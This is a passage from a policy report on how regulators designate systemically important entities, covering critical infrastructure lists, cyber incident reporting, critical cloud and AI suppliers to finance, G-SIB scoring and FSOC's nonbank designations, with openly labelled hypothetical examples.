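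The proposal met opposition from several sides and stalled in Congress, probably in part because of the bargain itself. A bank or utility that already has a regulator may see a new federal baseline as a second set of rules, however attractive the rewards. Protection against lawsuits may also take away a way for customers harmed by a breach to recover their losses.

President Biden adopted the idea without the bargain in NSM-22, which ordered a list of systemically important entities. These are organizations whose disruption or malfunction could cause serious harm that spreads across the country. The list was to be non-public and to guide where federal help should go first. The word "malfunction," like the wording of CISA's functions, could cover a corrupted model that keeps running. But a later president can easily drop a list created by memorandum, and the review that President Trump ordered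 in 2025 left its future uncertain.

### Who must report a cyber incident

These lists mostly help officials decide whom to help. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), by contrast, will impose reporting deadlines on companies. Once CISA's rule takes effect, a covered company will have 72 hours to report a qualifying cyber incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

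CISA's 2024 proposal would cover a company in any of the sixteen sectors if it met either a size test or a functional test. The size test would cover any company above the federal small-business limit for its industry. The functional tests vary by sector and can cover smaller organizations that do important work, such as a water utility serving more than 3,300 people. Companies would have to work out for themselves whether they met either test. ComplianceHub (2026) puts the number covered at more than 300,000, about four times the number of entries in the National Asset Database.

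Many commenters thought this number was too high. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), they also warned that reports of minor incidents would flood CISA and that the rule overlapped with other reporting requirements. CISA planned town halls on the proposal for the spring of 2026 but had to cancel some when the department's funding lapsed. It held a series in June, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary of CISA's notice, the agency asked which companies the rule would cover only because of their size, whether to keep that test, and whether to add criteria for cloud providers and for firms that manage other companies' computer systems.

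CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The draft final text was not public when Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so it was unclear how much CISA had narrowed the proposal.

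A large AI developer would probably meet the size test as an information technology company, without anyone having to judge how capable its models were or how many customers relied on them. If CISA has dropped that test, whether the developer is covered depends on the functional criteria. New criteria for cloud providers could then cover the company that hosts a model but not the company that made it. Either way, the reporting duty under CIRCIA concerns cyber incidents, so a developer whose model gave a user dangerous help, with no breach of any computer system, would probably have nothing to report.

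### Suppliers that the financial system depends on

Cloud computing led financial regulators to designate suppliers based on how much the financial sector depends on them. Regulators could tell each bank to manage its own suppliers, but no bank could see how many of its competitors used the same one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored this risk since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024).

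The European Union acted first. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, lets three EU financial authorities designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began by collecting the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They then assessed suppliers in two steps. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, they considered a supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily customers could replace it, how concentrated their reliance on it was, and the range of services it provided. The registers gave the authorities comparable records of who depended on whom, which DHS lacked when it asked states for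 nominations.

On November 18, 2025, the authorities published a list of 19 suppliers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. The list also includes data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

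In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" when disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The regime came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury made no designations until July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names four companies, which are European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Three regulators now oversee them jointly. The companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles that bind financial firms. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) predicts further designations as the regime develops.

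Neither of the first lists included an independent frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both included cloud companies that host frontier models, including Google, which also develops them. But the designations apply to the specific subsidiaries that serve financial firms. Google Cloud EMEA Limited is on the British list because banks use its cloud, and it would be listed even if Google didn't develop frontier models.

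Earlier in 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but the government has so far designated cloud and technology companies. Regulators must make sure that those companies can identify, manage and recover from disruptions to the critical services they provide to finance. If a bank used a model through a designated cloud, the regulators could reasonably ask how the cloud company would restore that service after an outage, but they would have much less basis for asking how the developer trained the model or whether it should have released it.

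### How a model supplier would be tested

Suppose a country has 100 banks, and 60 of them use a model from one developer, Company M. At 28 of those 60, employees use the model to draft documents and search files. They would work more slowly without it, but customers would hardly notice. The other 32 need it for work they cannot suspend for long, such as checking payments for fraud. A regulator should concentrate on those 32.

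| How the bank gets the model | Banks | Share of all banking assets | Time needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from M, with a backup model ready | 9 | 15% | 2 days |
| Directly from M, with no backup | 3 | 40% | 4 months |
| Inside fraud software from another company | 20 | 10% | 3 weeks |

The number of clients depends on how the regulator counts them. Only 12 banks have a contract with M. The other 20 buy fraud software from two companies that built their products on M's model, and some of those banks may not know it. A regulator that counts only direct contracts will miss most of the banks that an outage would affect. Size matters too, since the 32 banks are about a third of all banks but hold 65 percent of the assets.

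To judge substitutability, the regulator can ask what would happen if M's service stopped for a week. The nine banks with a backup would recover after two days, but 23 banks, which together hold half of the country's banking assets, would still have no replacement at the end of the week.

Concentration makes this a problem for the whole system. The three largest banks hold 40 percent of all assets, and they would all lose fraud checks at once. If each used a different developer, one developer's failure would affect only one bank, and the other two could keep processing payments normally.

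On these facts, M is a strong candidate for designation. If the three large banks each prepared a backup that they could switch to in two days, the case would be much weaker. M would still have 32 clients with essential work, but after two days only the 20 smaller banks, with 10 percent of assets, would be in difficulty. M would have changed nothing and its model would be just as capable, which is why people disagree about whether dependence should trigger designation for AI.

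Backups help only if they are independent. If M's model and its replacement both run on the same cloud, an outage there stops both. It therefore made sense for regulators to start with the cloud companies, which can be a shared point of failure even when banks use several models.

It is less clear whether any real developer is as important to banks as M. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2025 MIT study in which 60 percent of surveyed organizations had evaluated generative AI tools built for business, but only 5 percent had put one into production. Those figures are probably out of date, and they cover many industries. Regulators could get a better answer from the contract registers that DORA already requires, if banks record the models inside the software they buy.

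## How banks are classified by size and by score

Regulators can classify banks more easily than they can classify the suppliers banks depend on. The Dodd-Frank Act's asset threshold and the Basel Committee's relative score both need only figures that banks already report. Silicon Valley Bank did not qualify for the strictest treatment under either method, but when it failed in 2023, officials decided that it threatened the whole financial system.

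### The $50 billion line

The original threshold of $50 billion in assets applied to banking companies automatically, without any finding that a particular bank was dangerous. It was easy to apply and difficult to dispute, and a growing bank could anticipate crossing it.

Critics objected that the line covered too many banks. Brookings' *The heavy burden of being labelled systemically important*, an op-ed, accepted that giants such as JPMorgan and Citigroup belonged in the category. But it pointed out that the dozen or so companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets were mostly regional banks with little role in global finance. If one failed, larger competitors could probably take over its customers.

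A fixed line also treats similar firms very differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* calls the result a regulatory "cliff," where a covered firm competes with a nearly identical one that is exempt from the rules. The line covers more banks over time unless somebody raises it. A bank with $40 billion in assets that grows by 5 percent a year will cross $50 billion in its fifth year, even if every other bank and the economy are growing just as fast.

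In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the stricter standards to $250 billion in assets but let the Federal Reserve apply some of them from $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed created four tiers, which its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes. The lowest tier starts at $100 billion in assets and the second at $250 billion. The third covers banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity, and the top tier consists of G-SIBs. A bank can also move up from the lowest tier because of other risks, such as heavy reliance on short-term borrowing from markets. The United States therefore still uses fixed thresholds, but it has several, and some are based on measures other than assets.

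### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had only recently passed the old asset threshold when Congress raised it. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and its parent company's assets tripled from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Its assets of about $209 billion were four times the old threshold but still below the new one.

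That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own role, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had been slow to act on the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

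But the review also blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law. It concluded that they had lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. It estimated that under the liquidity rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required easily sold assets in December 2022, and 17 percent short by February.

Defenders of the 2018 law answered that bad management and weak supervision were enough to explain the failure. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the Fed's 2019 changes, disputed the claim that those changes were to blame. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now its vice chair for supervision, also blamed the bank's managers and supervisors. This argument has some merit, because the supervisors already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to act. The Fed's 2022 stress test would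 not have helped much either, since its main scenario assumed very low interest rates, whereas the bank failed because rates rose.

The liquidity estimate is the best evidence against the higher threshold, because it identifies a specific warning that the bank would have received under the old rules. It is less certain that the bank would have acted on the warning, and no ordinary reserve of liquid assets would have covered withdrawals as large as those of March 9. Raising the threshold probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

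The defenders have more trouble explaining how officials responded to the failure. Officials had classified the bank as less important while it was operating, but over the weekend after it failed, they used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors, including those with far more than the insured $250,000.

A relative score would have missed the bank too. Its assets were about 0.19 percent of the total exposures of the banks the Basel Committee compared at the end of 2022. That is worth roughly 19 points for size, and a bank needs an overall score of 130 to become a G-SIB. Officials feared that depositors would run from other banks with similar weaknesses, and neither a bank's assets nor its market share measures that risk.

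Michael Hsu, then acting comptroller of the currency (the regulator of national banks), suggested in 2024 that the United States create a domestic label for important banks that are not G-SIBs. According to Banking Dive, he argued that the label would clarify what was at stake if regulators supervised those banks weakly. Such a label would help only if it led supervisors to act sooner, since they had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems without one.

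### How the G-SIB score works

The Basel Committee measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy. It deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score:

- Size, because other banks cannot quickly take over the work of a very large one.
- Cross-border activity, because a failure is harder to manage when it involves many countries.
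- Interconnectedness, because banks that lend to and borrow from each other can pass on losses.
- Substitutability, because customers suffer more when few other banks offer the same service.
- Complexity, because a complicated bank takes longer and costs more to close down.

The five categories contain 13 indicators. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The committee averages the indicator scores in each category, giving some substitutability indicators less weight, then averages the five category scores and rounds to a whole number.

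The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. Banks that score at least 130 become G-SIBs, and their scores place them in buckets that require different amounts of extra capital. These amounts are percentages of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The thresholds and percentages below come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The number of banks in each bucket comes from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list.

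| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the list every November. G-SIBs must also have enough long-term debt and capital to absorb losses if they fail, plan for their own orderly closure and meet higher supervisory standards, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

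The same 29 banks were on the list in 2025 and 2026, and few changed buckets. The FSB (2025) announced that Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China had moved up and Deutsche Bank had moved down. In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG fell to bucket 1. The system reacts slowly. BNP Paribas (2026) said that its higher requirement, which is based on figures from the end of 2025, would apply from January 2028.

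### One bank's score

Bank A is invented, but the sample totals below are real figures for the end of 2024, in billions of euros. Basel records trading volume separately for bonds and for shares and other securities. The table combines the two and assumes Bank A has 2.5 percent of each.

| Indicator | Weight | Sample total | Bank A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: total exposures | 20% | 112,282 | 2,500 | 222.7 |
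| Cross-border: claims | 10% | 26,525 | 1,500 | 565.5 |
| Cross-border: liabilities | 10% | 21,778 | 1,100 | 505.1 |
| Interconnectedness: assets with other financial firms | 6.67% | 11,305 | 350 | 309.6 |
| Interconnectedness: liabilities to other financial firms | 6.67% | 11,117 | 360 | 323.8 |
| Interconnectedness: securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 | 400 | 198.0 |
| Substitutability: assets held for clients | 6.67% | 227,864 | 5,000 | 219.4 |
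| Substitutability: payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 | 100,000 | 289.9 |
| Substitutability: share and bond issues underwritten | 3.33% | 9,105 | 300 | 329.5 |
| Substitutability: trading volume | 3.33% | 493,546 | 12,339 | 250.0 |
| Complexity: privately traded derivatives | 6.67% | 715,872 | 25,000 | 349.2 |
| Complexity: hard-to-value assets | 6.67% | 756 | 25 | 330.7 |
| Complexity: trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 | 150 | 337.5 |

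Bank A scores about 223 for size, 535 for cross-border activity, 277 for interconnectedness, 266 for substitutability and 339 for complexity. The average is 328, which puts the bank in bucket 2, two points below the start of bucket 3.

Suppose Bank A replaces €2 billion of ordinary loans with hard-to-value assets, which have no reliable market price. Its holding of those assets rises from €25 billion to €27 billion, and the sample total rises from €756 billion to €758 billion. The bank's complexity score rises by 8.5 points, which adds 1.7 to the average. This brings the overall score to 329.8, which rounds to 330 and puts Bank A in bucket 3.

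The swap involved less than 0.1% of Bank A's exposures. If Bank A has €800 billion in risk-weighted assets, its extra capital requirement rises from €12 billion to €16 billion. It would need €4 billion more capital because of a €2 billion change in its assets, so a bank near a threshold has a strong reason to watch its score closely.

Bank A could also reach the threshold without changing anything itself. If other banks sold €50 billion of hard-to-value assets to investors outside the sample, Bank A's share of the remaining total would rise, lifting its score to 330. The Basel Committee acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that correcting one bank's data changes every bank's score.

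### The cap and supervisors' judgement

The committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points because it decided in 2013 that this category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody (holding assets for clients) more than it had intended. For example, a bank that scores 480 in each of the other four categories and 900 in substitutability would average 564 without the cap, which would put it in bucket 5. With the cap, it averages 484 and stays in bucket 4.

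According to *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, the cap on the substitutability score kept JPMorgan Chase's official score out of the top bucket for a twelfth consecutive year. Four other American banks also reached the 500-point limit but gained little from it. The cap is hard to defend on the committee's own reasoning, because a bank's failure would do exceptional damage if its customers had nowhere else to go.

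Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or moving one to a different bucket. Basel's rules reserve this for exceptional cases and require documented evidence about the effects of the bank's failure, not how likely it is to fail. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its requirement than to raise it, which guards against favouritism toward national champions, while the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the Basel Committee.

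Definitions can affect a bank's score as much as judgement can. An EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas's cross-border activity for G-SIB purposes (Mok, 2026, *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*). Halving Bank A's cross-border score would take about 54 points off its total, far more than selling a few awkward assets could.

In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) finalised changes to stop banks from making their year-end figures look better and opened a consultation on the wider framework. One change would raise the size at which banks outside the main sample must publish their indicators from €200 billion to €350 billion. According to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026), this could exempt 24 banks from reporting. Even the relative system needs a fixed threshold to decide which banks must report, and that threshold goes out of date.

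### Fixed and relative measures compared

The total exposures of the Basel sample grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because the sample changed. The size score of a bank with constant exposures of €1 trillion would have fallen from 151 to 89. If the threshold had been fixed at €1 trillion, the bank would have been at the threshold in both years, while many growing competitors crossed it.

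The relative score avoids that creep, but it cannot detect a danger that grows at every bank at once, because it measures only each bank's share of the business. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives and its borrowing from other banks, no bank's score would change. Some bank would also still rank first if all of them became much safer.

Because Basel scores banks by their shares and applies a fixed cutoff, the number of G-SIBs depends on how concentrated banking is. A hundred identical banks would each score 100, so none would qualify. If they merged in pairs, the resulting fifty would each score 200, so all would qualify. This approach makes sense for guarding against a single failure too big to handle, but less sense for guarding against many banks making the same mistake.

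The United States uses both approaches. American G-SIBs calculate two scores. The first is calculated much as in the Basel method. The second multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed numbers based on data from 2012 and 2013, and replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term market funding. Each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital requirements. The Fed wanted the fixed numbers to make requirements more predictable, because a bank's score would then depend only on its own activities.

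The two scores moved together until 2019 and then diverged. Over the next five years, the eight American G-SIBs' relative scores fell by 3 percent in total, while their fixed scores rose by 18 percent. The Fed attributes the gap mainly to inflation and economic growth, and argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept."

In March 2026 it proposed to divide most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for US economic growth. It would also set the capital requirement in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Bank A's €2 billion swap would then raise its capital requirement by at most €0.8 billion instead of €4 billion. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the average extra requirement would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent.

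The large banks' trade group wants a larger reduction in the G-SIB surcharge than the Fed has proposed. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, argue that the Fed's proposal would only partly correct for economic growth. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes the reduction and wants G-SIBs to hold more capital than they do now. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that the banks also disagreed among themselves over a change to the measure of short-term funding, which Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported but which worried JPMorgan and Bank of America.

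The Fed is right that a fixed measure counts inflation as risk. But in making its one-time reduction, the Fed assumes that the relative score measures risk accurately, and that score would have stayed flat even if all large banks had become more dangerous together. By the Fed's own figures, the eight banks' assets grew faster after 2020 than their earlier trend. The yearly adjustment has a better basis because it compares banks with the economy that would have to bear their losses. A bank's score would still rise if it grew faster than the economy, even if its competitors were growing just as fast.

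The Fed was close to completing these changes at the start of December 2026 and was considering a way to adjust its other fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Meanwhile, the gap between American and Basel requirements had become the widest on record, according to Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026).

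### Does the label promise a rescue?

Elliott and Litan worried that creditors would expect a rescue of institutions labeled systemically important, and the Basel Committee warns that banks may take more risk when investors expect one. But the label also brings requirements meant to make a rescue unnecessary, so it could increase or reduce risk overall.

*The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) tried to separate the two effects by studying how share prices reacted to news about the G-SIB rules. News of tougher regulation reduced the banks' market value. Officially naming banks as G-SIBs raised it, offsetting part of the loss. Investors may have taken the list as confirmation of which banks would be rescued, or been relieved that the uncertainty was over.

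Evidence on borrowing costs suggests the opposite. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) compares the borrowing costs of the largest American banks with their risk of insolvency to estimate how likely creditors thought a bailout was. That probability fell sharply after Lehman's collapse, and the banks paid more to borrow than their risk alone would explain. This is better evidence about creditors, whose expectations matter most here. But it covers the whole period of reform, including new powers to close failing banks, so it cannot isolate the effect of the label.

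Two bank failures in March 2023 suggest that governments largely ignore labels when deciding on rescues. Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a plan for orderly closure, but the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Holders of about 16 billion Swiss francs of its riskiest bonds lost their entire investment, while shareholders received something. Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB, but US authorities protected its depositors in full, though not its shareholders or bondholders.

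The evidence suggests that naming a bank as systemically important may slightly raise expectations of a rescue, and that credible plans to impose losses on creditors can more than offset this. A regulator that published a list without such plans would raise those expectations without offsetting them.

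## How nonbank financial companies are designated one by one

Banks do broadly similar work, so regulators can rank them by their balance sheets. Nonbank financial companies are harder to compare because an insurer, a mortgage lender and a fund manager of the same size could harm the financial system in different ways, or not at all. Congress therefore let officials decide which nonbanks to designate. Under Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can place a named nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and no company has held the designation since October 2018.

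### Eligibility and voting

A company is eligible only if finance accounts for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets, counting its subsidiaries. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a company meets the revenue test if it reached 85 percent in either of its last two fiscal years, so a single year below that level does not exempt it. Section 113 excludes banking companies because other parts of Dodd-Frank cover them.

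The 85 percent test is why FSOC designated GE Capital and not its parent, General Electric, which earned most of its revenue from industry. The test would also exclude an AI developer, even one whose model every bank relied on. FSOC can still monitor such companies, but it could not designate them under section 113. For example, its systemic risk committee recommended monitoring the growing debts of the cloud companies that run large data centers, according to the *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026).

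Congress added an anti-evasion clause, which lets FSOC disregard a corporate arrangement made to avoid coverage. Section 113, in the U.S. Code as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), makes the clause harder to use than an ordinary designation. FSOC must find that the company's financial activities "would" threaten stability, not just that they "could". It must also find that the company is organized or operates so as to evade the law, and it must send Congress its reasons. The Federal Reserve would then supervise only the financial activities, possibly in a separate holding company.

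FSOC can designate a company only if two-thirds of the voting members then serving approve, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes, so the secretary alone or any four members can block a designation. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year, but withdrawing one requires the same majority, including the secretary, who can therefore keep a company under supervision even if the other nine members vote to release it.

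FSOC must first send the company a written explanation of the proposed designation. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, and FSOC has another 30 days to schedule it. FSOC must make a final decision within 60 days of the hearing. In an emergency, FSOC can waive these steps by a two-thirds vote, but it must tell the company within 24 hours.

### The standards, the factors and the duties

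FSOC can designate a company if it finds either that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or that the company's activities could do so, given factors such as their size, concentration and connections to other firms. The second finding can apply even if the company is healthy. For example, a profitable firm might endanger its customers by selling them too many risky derivatives, without being in danger itself. FSOC based all four of its designations on the distress finding.

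Congress listed ten factors that FSOC must consider. Four help show how fragile a company is: its borrowing relative to its capital, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its financial assets, and its liabilities, especially short-term funding. Three concern who depends on it: other large financial firms, borrowers in general, and low-income, minority or underserved communities. The other three are the nature and scale of its activities, how much other regulators already oversee it, and whether it owns the assets it handles or manages them for others. FSOC can also consider any other risk-related factor.

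The law assigns no weights to the factors and sets no minimum for any of them, so two members could agree on every fact about a company and still vote differently.

FSOC can recommend standards on liquidity and public disclosure for designated companies, besides extra capital and closure plans, under the U.S. Code's *Council authority*. The Federal Reserve writes the standards. It proposed standards for designated insurers only in June 2016, and had not finished them when the last insurer's designation ended in 2018. FSOC had designated the insurers before anyone knew what the rules would require, so neither FSOC nor the insurers could say what designation would cost.

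### How one company's distress reaches others

FSOC's 2012 guidance described three routes by which a company's distress could spread. The first is exposure, in which lenders, investors and trading partners lose money because the company cannot pay them. The banks, local governments and retirement plans on Bernanke's list would have lost money this way if AIG had collapsed.

Asset liquidation can hurt firms that have never dealt with the company. Suppose an insurer has to sell $60 billion of corporate bonds quickly, and the sale pushes down the price of similar bonds by 5 percent. Other investors holding $1 trillion of those bonds would lose $50 billion on paper. Some might then have to sell too, which would push prices down further.

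The last route is the loss of a critical function or service that customers cannot readily replace. This is close to what the Basel Committee calls substitutability. This route most resembles a utility failure, because the harm comes from the missing service and can reach customers who have no money at stake in the company.

In 2023 FSOC added contagion to its list of ways financial distress can spread. Contagion occurs when trouble at one firm makes people lose confidence in others that look similar. Officials had feared this when Silicon Valley Bank failed earlier that year.

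### The 2012 process

FSOC began with a numerical screen. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012), a company moved to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met any one of five other thresholds:

- $30 billion in credit default swaps that other parties had written on the company's own debt
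- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in outstanding debt
- assets worth 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year equal to 10 percent of its assets

FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 companies met these thresholds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. Crossing them meant only that FSOC would examine a company more closely, without presuming it was dangerous.

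In the second stage, FSOC studied information that was public or that regulators already had. It grouped the ten legal factors into six categories. It used size, interconnectedness and substitutability to judge how much damage a company's distress could do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was. In the third stage, FSOC asked the companies that still looked worrying for more information and decided whether to propose a designation.

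Under the original process, a company received formal notice only when it entered the third stage, so FSOC could study it for months before the company had a chance to correct a mistake. In February 2015, after it had already made all four designations, FSOC agreed to notify companies within 30 days of starting an active second-stage review.

### The four designations

FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential Financial that September, and MetLife in December 2014. It thought each company's distress could spread in more than one way.

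| Company | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| AIG | Policyholders could withdraw savings and force large bond sales; many firms had exposure to AIG; businesses relied on its commercial insurance |
| GE Capital | It borrowed heavily in short-term markets, including from money market funds, and was a major lender to mid-sized businesses |
| Prudential | Customers could withdraw large sums from life insurance and annuities; it had extensive derivatives and other ties to large financial firms |
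| MetLife | It lent out securities for cash and borrowed from institutional investors, who could demand repayment and force it to sell assets |

The case for designating GE Capital was the most conventional. Like a bank, the company lent money for longer than it borrowed, and it had needed government support in the 2008 crisis.

The designations of insurers were more controversial. Roy Woodall, the voting member chosen for his insurance expertise, opposed designating Prudential and MetLife. He thought FSOC had relied on unrealistic scenarios in which huge numbers of policyholders cashed in their policies at once. A customer who cashes in a life insurance policy may pay a penalty and lose coverage that would be expensive to replace, while a bank depositor can usually withdraw money at no cost.

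AIG's near-collapse was weak evidence that policyholders would rush to cancel their life insurance. Its worst losses came from its credit default swaps and from lending out securities and investing the cash it received in mortgages. That made MetLife's securities lending a more plausible concern than a run by its policyholders. It also suggested that regulators might do better to control certain activities wherever they took place.

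A federal judge overturned MetLife's designation in March 2016, and FSOC rescinded GE Capital's three months later, after the company restructured. FSOC then withdrew the designations of AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

### Why FSOC did not designate asset managers

The idea of regulating activities gained support while FSOC was studying large asset managers. In 2013 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research published a study FSOC had requested on how asset managers might threaten financial stability. The industry objected strongly. In July 2014 FSOC told its staff to focus on products and activities across the industry, and it never designated an asset manager.

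The distress standard fits asset managers poorly. A fund manager may handle trillions of dollars, but the money belongs to its clients, and a separate custodian usually holds the assets. The manager may have little debt, and if it fails, clients can move their money to another one. Congress anticipated some of this by telling FSOC to consider whether a company manages assets or owns them.

The funds can still cause trouble because many let investors withdraw money every day while holding bonds that take longer to sell. If enough investors leave at once, the funds must sell bonds into a falling market. Breaking up the largest manager would not remove this danger, because the funds would hold the same bonds under different managers. Designating only the largest managers might also drive clients to competitors that run identical funds outside the stricter rules.

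A rule for all such funds makes more sense here. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limited hard-to-sell investments to 15 percent of a mutual fund's assets, no matter who managed the fund.

Money market funds show the weakness of relying on another agency. In 2012 FSOC proposed recommending reforms to the SEC, which adopted its own in 2014. In March 2020 investors again pulled large sums from funds holding corporate debt, and the Federal Reserve again had to support the market. FSOC can warn a regulator about a dangerous practice, but it cannot write the regulator's rules or ensure they are strong enough.

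### How the criteria changed with each administration

Section 113 leaves so much open that FSOC's guidance largely determines how hard it is to designate a company. FSOC has replaced that guidance twice since issuing it in 2012 and has proposed a third replacement.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Numerical screen of companies | Activities | Whatever approach suits the risk | Activities |
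| Cost-benefit test | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate of how likely distress is | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a "threat" | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The first Trump administration's December 2019 guidance reserved designation for rare cases that regulators could not handle by controlling an activity. It dropped the numerical screen and reduced the process to two stages. It also added what the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) called "off-ramps," which gave companies a chance to avoid or end a designation by reducing a risk.

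The Biden administration reversed most of the 2019 guidance in November 2023. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, removed the requirements to try an activities-based approach first, conduct a cost-benefit analysis, and estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress. FSOC wanted to be free to respond to a threat wherever it came from. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued that the 2019 guidance had created inappropriate hurdles, and said that by some estimates a designation under it could take six years.

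In March 2026 FSOC, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the change would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation." Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), FSOC would start by looking for risky products and practices across financial markets. If it found a risky product or practice, it would normally work with the agencies that already regulated it, and could ask an agency to explain in writing what it planned to do. FSOC would consider designating a company only if that approach failed or could not work.

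The company would then get another chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to address the risk within 180 days. The notice and hearing periods in the law could take another 120 days. The two stages together could take about ten months, not counting FSOC's own analysis. FSOC would keep its emergency power to move faster.

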